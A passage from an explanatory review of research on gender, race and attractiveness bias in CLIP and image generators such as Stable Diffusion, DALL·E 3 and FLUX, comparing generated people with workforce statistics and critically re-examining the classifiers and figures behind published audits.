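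The racial result is better evidence of a norm than a count of generated pictures would be, because the test photographs were balanced, so the result can't be due to a larger number of white faces. The gender result is much weaker. Men were less marked than women, but CLIP still gave a higher score to a caption that named the gender for nearly three quarters of them.

A second experiment supports the racial finding. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) blended photographs of Black men into photographs of white men in steps of 5% and measured how closely CLIP matched each blend to the labels "Black", "White" and "person". The score for "Black" changed with the mixture. The scores for "White" and "person" were almost identical and barely changed across the series, so CLIP treated the two labels as nearly interchangeable for these images.

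The effect varies with the photographs, though. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) ran a similar comparison on three sets of faces, and CLIP scored the caption that didn't mention race higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of the white faces.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* offers a simpler explanation for CLIP's male default, which is that its training images included more men than women. Software classed 42% of the people in LAION-400M as men and 35% as women. White people, at about 28%, outnumbered the next largest group by four to one, although the software could not assign a race to more than half of the people. LAION-400M is an imitation of CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has never released. Both the larger number of men and caption habits could contribute to the male default.

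### What Stable Diffusion's "person" resembled

CLIP only labels pictures, but the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 used a CLIP-type encoder to process prompts. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) examined which groups Stable Diffusion's "person" most resembled. They generated 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts. One prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person", and the others specified a gender, continent or country. To compare two prompts, they used CLIP to measure how similar each picture from one was to each picture from the other, then averaged the 2,500 scores. A score of 1 means identical.

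| "Person" compared with | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Man | 0.64 |
| Woman | 0.59 |
| Person of nonbinary gender | 0.41 |
| Person from Europe | 0.71 |
| Person from North America | 0.68 |
| Person from Africa or Asia | Just over 0.4 |
| Person from the USA | 0.77 |
| Person from Papua New Guinea | 0.31 |

The geographical differences are large, and when Ghosh and Caliskan looked at the pictures, they saw light-skinned faces for "person" and for the places that scored highest. The gap between men and women is only 0.05. Similarity scores also don't measure how many men and women a model draws, so a model that drew equal numbers of each could produce scores like these if its women varied more in hair and makeup.

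The scores also can't distinguish a norm from a default. If nearly everyone a model draws for "a person" is white, the pictures will resemble those for mostly white countries, however the model depicts other groups. Differences in variety are closer to evidence of markedness. Pictures of people from the United States, Britain or Germany varied a good deal, while those of people from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh or Ethiopia were nearly uniform. Wolfe and Caliskan had found a similar pattern in CLIP, which represented photographs of white people as less alike than those of any other racial group.

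The researchers made their best-known finding by accident. Stable Diffusion's safety filter kept replacing pictures of women from certain countries with black squares, so they used software that detects sexual content to score the pictures that got through. The average score for sexual suggestiveness was 0.04 for "man" and 0.26 for "woman". It was 0.77 for a woman from Venezuela, 0.73 for Colombia, 0.63 for Peru and 0.62 for Mexico, compared with 0.32 for the United States and 0.16 for Britain. The filter had already blocked 17 of the 150 pictures for Venezuela, Colombia and Peru, so the true figures were probably higher.

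The paper describes this as the sexualization of women of colour, but its figures support a narrower claim about Latin American women. India scored 0.39, a little above the United States, and Egypt scored 0.28, a little below it. Ethiopia (0.14) and Japan (0.13) scored lowest of the eleven countries compared. The exact numbers need caution because Colombia's averages for "sexy" and "neutral" add up to 1.24, which shouldn't be possible if the detector divides a total probability of 1 among its categories. But the blocked pictures and the researchers' own inspection support the same general pattern as the scores.

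### One face made from many

Similarity scores mean little to most people, and some researchers have tried to show a model's average person as a single picture. Luccioni and colleagues blended faces this way in *Stable Bias*. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) turned the idea into a tool for the public and tried it on 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a refugee", with the open model Stable Diffusion XL. The prompts didn't include "a person", so the composites show how the method works but add no evidence about that prompt.

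The tool generates many portraits for a prompt and uses software to find 468 points on each face. It throws out profiles and tilted heads, then rotates, scales and shifts the remaining pictures until the eyes line up. Finally, for each pixel, it takes the median colour, the middle value when all the portraits' values are put in order.

Using the median instead of the average makes a composite sharper, but when outputs fall into two distinct groups, it can show the larger group and erase the smaller one. Suppose that at one pixel on the cheek, 55 portraits have a light value of 200 and 45 have a dark value of 80. The average is 146, a medium tone that none of the portraits has. The median is 200, the same as if all 100 were light. If six of the light portraits had been dark instead, the median would have been 80.

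The headline result, that software classed 34 of the 40 composites as men, doesn't show that 85% of the people Stable Diffusion XL drew were men. A model that drew 60% men for each of those 34 prompts could produce the same set of faces. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that very different mixtures of people can give similar composites. Blending also removes backgrounds, clothing and posture, which can carry stereotypes too, and the filter may discard some groups more often if the model draws their faces badly. For "a receptionist", the researchers had to remove clip-art pictures by hand before the composite resembled the others.

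They then tested whether composites help people notice bias. They recruited American adults to match the population by gender, age, race and political affiliation, and 291 gave usable answers. Some saw the 40 composites, and the rest saw a table with the share of men and women and the average skin tone for each prompt. Everyone judged the skew across five broad kinds of role, such as white-collar and criminal.

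Readers who saw the faces and readers who saw the table both noticed the main patterns, including lighter skin in white-collar roles and darker skin in criminal ones. Readers spent an average of 56 seconds looking at the faces and 83 seconds looking at the table. Both sets of readers became less likely to believe that AI treats groups equally, with agreement falling from 3.39 to 2.64 on a five-point scale. The researchers found no significant difference in comprehension or concern between the formats.

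The composite faces were faster than the table and conveyed the direction of a bias about as well. Readers rated the table slightly higher for clarity and for usefulness to the public, though neither difference met the study's strict threshold. Those who saw composites also reported a male skew among vulnerable roles such as refugees, which the table's readers did not report to a significant degree. One would expect this, since a composite turns a majority into a single face. Readers were not asked how varied the people within a role were, which they could have partly judged from the table's gender percentages but not at all from a composite.

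The study also found that Republicans were more concerned after seeing the faces than after seeing the table (3.90 versus 3.02). This was one of two significant interactions among 114 tests, and about one would appear by chance at a threshold of 0.01. The finding would need replication before a campaign relied on it.

### Better-looking than photographs

A prompt can leave open a person's attractiveness as well as their gender, race and age. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied attractiveness in images from 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. Most of their prompts named a racial or national group, a sex and one of eight jobs, so they don't show whom a model draws without those details. But no prompt mentioned beauty, so the generators determined how attractive the faces were.

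The researchers compared 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs of real people, using three programs that score attractiveness. The two main measures came from programs trained on human ratings in the SCUT and MEBeauty photograph collections. The third came from a program that labels celebrity photographs. The generated faces scored higher by an average of 1.23 standard deviations on the SCUT measure, 0.94 on MEBeauty and 0.43 on the third. If scores follow a bell curve, the average generated face scored higher than about nine in ten photographs on the SCUT measure.

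The size of that gap depends on which photographs are used. More than three quarters of the originals came from FairFace, which contains mostly ordinary snapshots. The gap nearly vanished on both main measures, at 0.06 and 0.02, when the comparison used MEBeauty photographs alone, but it was 1.98 and 1.08 against the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits.

Human ratings gave a firmer result. In a separate study, 550 American adults rated 1,374 of the faces from 1 to 7, seeing only an oval crop without hair or clothes. Photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures averaged higher, from 0.34 points higher for Stable Diffusion 3 to 2.06 points higher for GPT Image 1.5.

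By automated scores, generated faces' advantage in attractiveness over photographs shrank in newer models, but human ratings showed no consistent decline. The automated advantage fell from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations between versions 6 and 8 of Midjourney, and from 1.15 to 0.65 between GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2. In human ratings, Midjourney's advantage grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points, and OpenAI's fell only from 2.06 to 1.81. Three recent products from Google and xAI had no advantage by the automated average, but people still found their faces better-looking than the photographs.

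Alvero and colleagues suspect that programs trained on real photographs miss whatever makes the latest synthetic faces appealing, but they didn't test this. The SCUT measure's correlation with human ratings was 0.48, just under the minimum of 0.50 they had set in advance. They therefore base claims about how attractive the faces are on human ratings and use the programs to compare groups.

In those comparisons, averaged across systems and measures, faces from prompts for white people scored highest, and faces from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people scored lowest. White faces ranked first on SCUT and Korean faces ranked first on MEBeauty, but the same three groups ranked lowest on all three measures, with Nigerian faces last. On both main measures, white faces outscored Black and Nigerian faces in all 27 systems.

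The scoring programs may themselves be biased. A program trained on the SCUT collection has learned only from Asian and white faces, rated by people in China. The researchers checked for bias in two ways. First, they scored real photographs and found a gap between white and Black people of 0.23 points on SCUT's five-point scale, compared with 0.61 among generated faces. Then they measured how much higher each group's generated faces scored than photographs of the same group, which cancels out any fixed penalty a program applies to Black faces. The increase was still larger for white faces, by 0.73 standard deviations on SCUT and 0.69 on MEBeauty.

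The checks can't rule out that a program responds less to the same flattering changes, such as smoother skin or softer light, on a Black face than on a white one. Adjusting for age, skin lightness, weight, blur and 38 other visible features left 77% of the SCUT gap between white and Black faces and 99% of the MEBeauty gap, so paler skin alone doesn't explain the order.

Newer models don't necessarily have a smaller racial gap. On the SCUT measure, the gap was 0.50 points in the first FLUX model and 1.09 in the same company's FLUX.2. Seeing unusually attractive generated faces may affect how people judge real ones, and the researchers examined this separately in a hiring experiment.

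### Does any baseline fit?

The claim that a model presents one group as the norm usually starts from a count, which can be checked against a real population. The world's population doesn't justify the count. Asia has over 60% of the world's people, yet the software classed only six of the 3,200 people in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* as Asian. Ghosh and Caliskan note that light-skinned Western men are less than a quarter of humanity, which is a generous upper limit.

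Comparing the images with a national population narrows the gap but does not close it. Of the 291 Americans whom Ding and colleagues recruited to match their country's population, 55% were white. That is a rough guide, but no reasonable count of Americans would find that 96% are white. Some European countries might come near that figure, but neither OpenAI nor Google builds its products specifically for them. Gemini's output was 94% women, far above the share in any country, and GPT's was 71% men, while most countries have a roughly even split.

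Stable Diffusion's user base is also very unlikely to justify a figure of 96%, though a company could argue that its pictures should resemble its users. At least 96% of users would have to be white, which is improbable even for a service used only in the United States and Britain. Ghosh and Caliskan found no official user figures and relied on web trackers, which placed most users in those two countries. They also warn that users who see people like themselves in the pictures may assume that the system works well and dismiss complaints from everyone else.

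The most serious defence of the racial default is that someone who types "a person" in English may reasonably expect a person from an English-speaking country, just as someone typing in Japanese may expect a Japanese one. Markedness theory lends this some support. Wolfe and Caliskan cite the linguist Willi Mayerthaler's view that what goes unmarked agrees with "the typical attributes of the speaker". They trace CLIP's behaviour to its English training text, which was collected with search terms from English Wikipedia.

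This could explain a tilt toward white people, but not one as large as 96%, because English speakers are far more varied than that. It also doesn't explain the gender results, because GPT and Gemini drew opposite genders from the same English words, and GPT switched from men to women when "a human being" became "someone".

Some evidence also suggests that "English-speaking" is too broad a description of the default. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined a step that most users never see, in which a language model rewrites the prompt before the system generates an image. They submitted 280 English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", to three commercial systems, then resubmitted each one with a country or region named and the prompt translated into a language spoken there.

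For each place, the researchers measured how far the rewritten prompt differed in meaning from the rewritten version of the plain English prompt, with 0 meaning no difference. The United States scored lowest on all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by Britain at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, in Finnish, scored highest, at up to 0.47. English-speaking countries got clichés too. When the researchers gave the rewritten prompts to two open image models, the pictures of Australia gained kangaroos and those of Britain gained pubs.

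This is closer to a test of norm and exception than a count is, because it measures how much a system adds when someone names a place. But it concerns scenes and cultures and shows little about race, since the systems treated Finland, a mostly white country, as the greatest exception. The Finnish prompts were also translated, while the American and British ones stayed in English, so language may account for some of the distance.

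Typing "a person" in Hindi, Yoruba or Portuguese would test the language defence more directly. If the people in the images changed to match speakers of each language, the white default would look more like something specific to English prompts, though it would still misrepresent English speakers. The defence would fail if the people stayed white. The counts from GPT, Gemini and Stable Diffusion can't settle this because all of those prompts were in English.

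## Occupations compared with the real workforce

When a prompt names a job instead of just "a person", auditors can compare the images with official statistics on who does that job. Most audits of job pictures take their baseline from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the share of women and of the main racial groups in each occupation.

Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for 100 photos of the faces of people in each of ten occupations, then compared the results with 2021 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. White people made up 99% of the software developers in the pictures, compared with 56% of those in the American workforce. Every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant in the pictures was a woman.

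The labels came from CLIP, which compared each picture with an average of real photographs of each group. The only racial options were White, Black and Asian, so a developer who looked Latino had to be labeled as one of the three. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to process prompts, so the 99% figure comes from images classified by a component of the system that made them.

Race and gender in the images also varied with pay. Software developers and pilots, who earn more, were whiter and more male in the images than in workforce statistics, and housekeepers were less white and more female. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks on average, and Stable Diffusion drew most chefs as white and most cooks as non-white. Bianchi and colleagues count this as amplification, but the model reversed the real difference, since a larger share of cooks than of chefs is white.

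In 2023, Bloomberg reporters sorted Stable Diffusion's pictures of jobs by pay and skin tone and found a similar gradient. People with lighter skin dominated the pictures of high-paid jobs, and people with darker skin were more common in pictures of low-paid ones.

### Later versions of Stable Diffusion

In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of people in ten jobs with three versions of Stable Diffusion, using 50 pictures per job. Two classifiers labelled each person's gender, and human annotators settled disagreements. Two of the ten jobs produced only one gender in version 1.5, compared with eight in SDXL, which was released nine months later. The share of cooks shown as men rose from 55% in version 1.5 to 72% in version 2.1 and 100% in SDXL.

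Wu and colleagues measured how far the images were from an even gender split and didn't use workforce figures. This omission hardly matters for the eight jobs, because none of them is done only by men or only by women in real life, so a set of images showing only one gender overstates that gender's share.

Race changed less predictably between version 1.5 and SDXL. The share of software developers labelled white fell from 100% to 85%, while the share of taxi drivers labelled Asian rose from 21% to 68%. The race labels are less reliable, since the two classifiers agreed on only 56% of the pictures before the annotators contributed.

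In the largest comparison across versions, *Newer Is Not Fairer* (September 2026), Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion. They chose ten jobs they classed as historically male and ten they classed as historically female, wrote five neutral phrasings for each job, and made 20 images per phrasing on each version. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people as men, while men's average share of the real workforce across the same 20 jobs is almost exactly half.

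The breakdown below combines figures that Gupta and Brown report with others that follow from them.

| | Men, all 20 jobs | Men, male-dominated jobs | Men, female-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 49.7% | 80.2% | 19.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 93.8% | 60.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 95.7% | 58.9% |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 96.5% | 65.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 95.0% | 45.2% |

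The share of men peaked in SDXL and then fell, almost entirely in the jobs that women dominate. Among pilots it rose instead, from between 80 and 88% in earlier versions, slightly below the real 91%, to 98% in version 3 Medium.

### Amplification or a general male skew

Across the four versions, men made up about 95% of the people pictured in male-dominated jobs, compared with about 80% of the real workforce, so the model amplified the existing imbalance. In female-dominated jobs, men made up 57.6% of the people pictured but only about 19% of the workforce, so the model reversed the large female majority instead of exaggerating it. In version 2.1, DeepFace classified 83% of the teachers and 78% of the social workers as men.

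A model that draws too many men in every kind of job has a general male skew. In jobs that men dominate, a general skew and amplification both increase the share of men, so either could explain a set of engineer pictures that is 96% men. Pictures of nurses and librarians are more informative because a general skew would increase the share of men in them, while amplification would increase the share of women.

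Odds give a rough way to separate a uniform preference for men from amplification. Suppose a model multiplies the odds of drawing a man by five, whatever the job. A workforce that is 80% men has four men for every woman, so the model will draw twenty men for every woman, or about 95% men. For a workforce that is 19% men, it will draw 54% men. Both results are close to what Gupta and Brown found, so a uniform preference for men could account for nearly all of their numbers, including the ones that look like amplification.

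In Bianchi and colleagues' images, all the flight attendants were women, although women are only a slight majority in the real workforce, so a preference for men can't explain the result. All the nurses in their images were women too. In Gupta and Brown's images, 35 to 42% of the nurses were men, depending on the version.

### Checking the male nurses

Updates to Stable Diffusion can't easily explain the disagreement over nurses, because other researchers tested some of the same versions. Wu and colleagues found only women among the nurses generated by versions 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) labelled 500 SDXL nurses by hand and found no men. But DeepFace classified 40% of Gupta and Brown's SDXL nurses as men.

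The prompts differ somewhat. Wu and colleagues asked for faces and Vandewiele and colleagues for portraits, while three of Gupta and Brown's five phrasings asked for someone working or in a workplace. But the classifier is a more worrying explanation. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated faces from prompts that named a gender and checked whether classifiers assigned the same gender. On plain faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace recognised 99.6% of the men but only 51.1% of the women, and classified the other women as men. FairFace recognised 96.8% of the same women.

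*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports a similar gap. On 40,000 faces from eight generators, DeepFace got the gender right 81% of the time and FairFace 99%.

Correcting the version 2.1 row of the table with Doh and colleagues' error rates removes the reversal in female-dominated jobs but not the amplification in male-dominated ones. DeepFace labelled 41.1% of the people in female-dominated jobs as women. The corrected share is (0.411 − 0.004) / (0.511 − 0.004), or 80%, against 81% in the workforce. In male-dominated jobs, the corrected share of men is 92%, still well above the 80% in the workforce.

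That correction is probably too strong. A third of the women in Doh and colleagues' pictures were Black, and DeepFace recognised only 32.5% of them as women, whereas Gupta and Brown's pictures showed mostly white people. One of the two researchers checked 50 random pictures from version 2.1 by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48. If DeepFace had missed half the women, there should have been about ten disagreements.

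But 50 pictures are too few to rule out a smaller error. Two mistakes in 50 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. If all of those mistakes were women in female-dominated jobs whom DeepFace took for men, the real share of men in the pictures of those jobs would be about 30%, which is higher than in the workforce but far from a majority. The excess of men in male-dominated jobs looks reliable, but someone would have to label the pictures again, with a better classifier or by hand, to check whether most of the teachers, social workers and hair stylists are really men.

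The improvement in version 3 Medium is uncertain for the same reason. Doh and colleagues found that DeepFace recognised 76.5% of the women from the closely related 3.5 Medium, up from 51.1% for version 2.1. Some of the fall in male teachers and social workers may therefore be due to newer pictures being easier for DeepFace to classify.

Image size is another reason to doubt SDXL's peak. Stability AI built SDXL and version 3 Medium for pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but Gupta and Brown ran all four versions at 512 by 512 on a consumer graphics card. At half their intended width, the two models can produce cropped or malformed figures. Vandewiele and colleagues ran SDXL at full size. Wu and colleagues provide some independent support for the peak. They also found a stronger gender skew in SDXL than in its predecessors, but it was towards women in some jobs and men in others.

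Gupta and Brown acknowledge that some of the job titles are ambiguous. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (29% women) or a housekeeping cleaner (89%), so they used a weighted average of 46%. "Scientist" covers both physics, where about 20% are women, and psychology, where about 75% are. These ambiguities don't change the main result. Women made up 8 to 20% of the cleaners in the generated images and 1 to 18% of the scientists, below their real share under even the most male-dominated reading of either title. Without cleaners, the other nine jobs in the female-dominated group are about 54% men in the images and 15% in the workforce.

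They also found that the pictures from newer versions vary more with wording. The share of men varied across the five phrasings with a standard deviation of 9.6 points in version 1.5 and 13.3 in version 3 Medium. With only 20 pictures per phrasing, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of about 11 points when about half the pictures for a job show men. Version 3 Medium had more such jobs, so part of the increase may be noise.

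The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 is too small to be reliable. It covers five jobs, with one prompt phrasing and 20 pictures for each. The model drew 80% men among programmers, 70% among firefighters and 100% among construction workers, usually a smaller share than Stable Diffusion did. The five results average 70% men, though the paper gives 68.5%, which is impossible with 100 pictures.

### Thirteen commercial generators

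*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tests the general skew more cleanly because it includes jobs that men and women do in roughly equal numbers. Contreras, who works for the AI-testing company Aymara, ran each of 75 prompts once on each of 13 commercial models in the summer of 2025. A language model judged whether each picture showed a man, and it agreed with a human rater on 135 of 140 pictures.

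The table shows the share of men in all the pictures and in those from four of the models. Each model's figures come from about 25 pictures per column, so the margin of error can reach 20 percentage points.

| | Male-dominated jobs | Balanced jobs | Female-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81% | 50% | 17% |
| All 13 models | 93% | 68% | 22.5% |
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 96% | 88% | 16% |
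| Runway Gen-4 | 96% | 40% | 4% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64% | 44% | 37.5% |

The models drew men two-thirds of the time even in the balanced jobs, where there is little or no stereotype to exaggerate. Luccioni and colleagues had found a similar shortage of women in evenly split jobs with older models.

Contreras writes that in female-dominated jobs, the generators drew 5.6 points fewer men than the workforce has, but the paper's own figures show more men in the pictures (22.5%) than in the workforce (17.0%). The gap is small enough to be chance. Still, the paper concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes in general, when on average they did so only in jobs where men were already the majority.

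Amplification in the female-dominated jobs may not show up in these averages if a male skew cancels it. The odds suggest this happened. If a model doubled the odds of drawing a man in every job and also multiplied the odds of whichever gender holds the majority by 1.5, the workforce figures would give about 93% men in the male-dominated jobs, 66% in the balanced ones and 21% in the female-dominated ones, all within two points of the results. On these numbers, the models have both a general male skew and a tendency to exaggerate the majority gender in each job.

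Models differ widely in how much they exaggerate the workforce's gender imbalances and how much they skew male overall. Gen-4 exaggerated the imbalance in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, but showed no sign of a male skew in balanced ones. Recraft V3 drew a man for almost every balanced job. Nova Canvas reduced the imbalances, drawing more women in male-dominated jobs than the workforce has and more men in female-dominated ones. Amazon's other model, Titan, drew 75% men in male-dominated jobs, but it refused nine of the 25 prompts for those jobs, mostly ones about authority figures.

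The baseline may also be inaccurate. Contreras asked four chatbots to find the share of men in each job and used the median. Their answers mostly agreed, typically falling within about four percentage points of each other for the American figures, but chatbots that draw on the same web page would give similar answers even if the page were wrong.

Images can show women in the same proportion as the real workforce and still stereotype them through expression and pose. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes an audit of 15,000 DALL·E 2 pictures in which women in female-dominated jobs smiled and tilted their heads down more often than men did.

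### Surgeons, nurses and paramedics

Hospitals have both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, and several research teams have audited how image generators depict them. Ali and colleagues found that two of three generators overwhelmingly depicted surgeons as men, according to Vandewiele and colleagues.

Vandewiele and colleagues tested five hospital jobs on six models that anyone can download and run. They asked for a realistic portrait, using a plain prompt and four variants that each added one adjective ("aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral"), and made 100 pictures per prompt. They labelled the gender in all 15,000 pictures themselves and report that it was so strongly marked that hardly any were in doubt. The figures here show men per 100 pictures for the plain prompt.

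| Model | Surgeon | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 0 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 100 | 99 | 72 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen-Image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 98 | 99 | 99 | 79 | 0 |
| SDXL | 100 | 97 | 84 | 82 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 17 | 90 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The models drew no male nurses in 3,000 attempts, however the prompt was worded. About 13% of registered nurses in the United States are men, so models that matched the workforce would have drawn close to 400. This is the best evidence that generators amplify female majorities as well as male ones, and it doesn't depend on a classifier.

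Five of the six models also exaggerated the male majority among surgeons. Vandewiele and colleagues cite 17% as the share of UK surgeons who are women, but these five models drew between zero and two women in a hundred.

In FLUX.1-dev's images, 83 of 100 surgeons and 96 of 100 paramedics were women, but most cardiologists were men. This pattern fits neither amplification nor a general male skew, and the paper offers no explanation beyond differences in design and training data. Black Forest Labs' commercial FLUX1.1 [pro] drew only men in the male-dominated jobs that Contreras tested, so a result for one model is weak evidence about related models.

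The adjectives greatly changed the share of men for some models. "Corporate" raised it to 67% among FLUX.1-dev's surgeons, and "beautiful" lowered it to 5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew 94% men for "corporate" portraits of paramedics and 21% for "beautiful" ones. Qwen-Image's results barely changed, except that "beautiful" made a third of its paramedics women. The paper's headline averages pool all five wordings, which in several cases makes a model look more balanced than it is when the prompt names only the job.

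### The same job in nine languages

English uses "doctor" for either gender, while German has "Doktor" and "Doktorin". German speakers traditionally use the masculine form when they don't know or don't want to specify the person's gender, which linguists call the generic masculine. A German speaker who types "Doktor" may intend a neutral prompt, but the model has learned from text where the word often means a man.

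Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, tested how much this matters. They translated prompts for 150 occupations from English into eight other languages, had native speakers check the translations, and ran the prompts on five multilingual models. Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish have gendered words for jobs. English and Japanese have gendered pronouns, and Chinese and Korean have neither. The researchers generated 100 images per prompt, more than 1.8 million in total, and labeled them with FairFace.

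The measure is the average distance from an even gender split, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. Picking gender at random would give a score of about 0.04 with 100 pictures per prompt. All five models scored well above that, but the scores had no clear link to grammar. Prompts in languages without gendered nouns still produced strongly skewed pictures. MultiFusion's pictures were considerably more skewed in Spanish than in French, although job titles work in much the same way in both languages.

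Grammar could still affect the images that a particular word produces. With the same model and the same starting noise, English "doctor" and German "Doktor" gave nearly identical portraits, except that one looked like a woman and the other like a man.

The researchers then tried three ways round the masculine form:

- An indirect description, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" in place of "an accountant", reduced the skew on average but left a lot of it. It also made the pictures less like what the user asked for. Models tended to show someone at work in a busy scene, and MultiFusion needed about 122 attempts to produce 100 visible faces, up from 109.
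- The German gender star, as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer of any gender, helped slightly. It often turned men into women but not women into men. The model's text encoder splits the word into a masculine stem, a star and a feminine ending, and it seems to give the star little weight, so the result reads much like the feminine form.
- Explicitly feminine job titles produced women almost every time, including in jobs that men dominate.

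These models can draw a female firefighter when the prompt uses the feminine title. A low score can mean that a model doesn't understand the language. Prompts in languages a model wasn't trained on scored close to chance, and the pictures were often almost random.

When the Technical University of Munich (TUM) publicised the study in October 2025, Rinner (2025) wrote that the models amplify gender biases, and quoted one of the researchers, Alexander Fraser, as saying that language structures have "a considerable influence". The study can't establish amplification because its baseline is an even gender split rather than the real workforce. It shows that the pictures have a gender imbalance that changes with the language, but not that accountants in the pictures are more often male than accountants in Germany or Spain.

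In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared images from five models, including Midjourney 6.1 and DALL·E 3, with German workforce statistics from the Federal Employment Agency and again found systematic biases. They also collected people's judgements of bias in the images, which agreed only partly with the standard measures.

### Pictures that overshoot the workforce

Some commercial systems err in the other direction. In the pilot by Raza and colleagues, DALL·E 3 drew women as seven of ten chief executives and six of ten software engineers. In Gupta and Brown's workforce figures, women are 31% of chief executives and 22% of computer programmers. Ten pictures is a small sample, but for either job, a model that matched those shares would draw this many women in only about one in a hundred sets of ten. The gap was wider for nurses, with women making up three of the ten DALL·E 3 drew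 but 87% of the real workforce.

The racial makeup of the people in the images was just as far from that of the American workforce. Among the people whom the annotators labelled Asian, Black or White, DALL·E 3's software engineers were 90% Asian and 10% Black, its chief executives were 80% Asian, and its nurses were all Asian. The images had little racial variety, since DALL·E 3 had replaced the familiar default with an unusual one.

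A likely cause is that developers deliberately diversify the images. Bianchi and colleagues had already noticed that DALL·E's pictures of jobs showed a wider range of skin tones and genders than Stable Diffusion's, which they attributed to OpenAI's safeguards. Nova Canvas may be another example, although Contreras could only infer that from the output. In jobs where women are 19% of the workforce, 36% of the people Nova Canvas drew were women, which is more than their real share but less than half.

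### How far "amplifies" holds

Image generators exaggerate real imbalances most clearly for gender in jobs that men dominate. Gupta and Brown, Contreras, and Vandewiele and colleagues used different labels and models, and all found a higher share of men in the images than in the real workforce for most of these jobs. DALL·E 3, Nova Canvas and FLUX.1-dev are exceptions, at least for the jobs and prompt wordings tested.

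Jobs held mostly by women have to be considered individually. In hand-labelled pictures, several current models produced no male nurses. Averaged over many such jobs, the gender balance is close to that of the real workforce in Contreras's study but far more male in Gupta and Brown's, though DeepFace may account for much of the second result. This evidence does not support a general claim that generators exaggerate female majorities or that they usually reverse them.

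The evidence that AI images exaggerate the make-up of a profession is weakest for race, mainly because few audits have compared the images with the workforce job by job. Bianchi and colleagues' images of software developers remain the clearest example. Gupta and Brown found that white people made up 57% of the images from version 1.5 and 62% from version 3 Medium. The share was 69% among judges and 47% among social workers, but they left the comparison with employment figures for later work. In Raza and colleagues' study, all the software engineers generated by Google's Imagen 4.0 were white, while none of those generated by DALL·E 3 were. Because results vary by model and job, a claim that AI images exaggerate the racial make-up of a profession needs to name both.

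## Everyday scenes, families and named nationalities

Pictures of people at work are among the easiest to audit because governments count who does each job. People also ask for pictures of a birthday party, a happy family or someone doing the laundry, and official statistics cover few of these scenes. An auditor can still count who appears in the pictures, but it is harder to say who should appear.

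### Activities, places and objects

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,217 prompts meant to leave the person's gender open. Of these, 1,405 describe things American crowdworkers had recently done, such as brushing their teeth. Another 737 name places, 500 name common objects and 575 name jobs. A language model turned each entry into a phrase such as "a person at the hospital" or "a person and a pillow". The researchers also replaced "a person" with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague".

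The study used 40 pictures for each of the five wordings on each of five open models (two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5), 3,217,000 in total. Software cut each person out of the picture, and a vision-language model labelled the cutout "female", "male" or "unclear". Cropping matters because the model might otherwise guess "female" from a kitchen in the background. In a test on 229 photographs that each showed one person, the model's label matched the human annotators' label 228 times.

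The researchers then dropped pictures in which nobody had a clear gender and pictures that showed both a man and a woman. They also dropped a model's results for any prompt with fewer than 100 usable pictures out of 200, which left 2,293,295 pictures. The filter removed 6% of the job pictures but 38% of the activity pictures. Because it excludes pictures of men and women together, the results reveal little about couples and families.

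An algorithm grouped prompts with similar meanings, giving 165 groups of activities, 91 of places, 62 of objects and 76 of jobs. The percentages below are women's average share of the pictures in a group, across all five models.

| Prompts | Groups with many women | Groups with few women |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, mowing 3%, car maintenance 8% |
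| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Car-related places 7%, industrial workplaces 9% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26%, musical instruments 27% |
| Jobs | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | Installation 0%, construction 1% |

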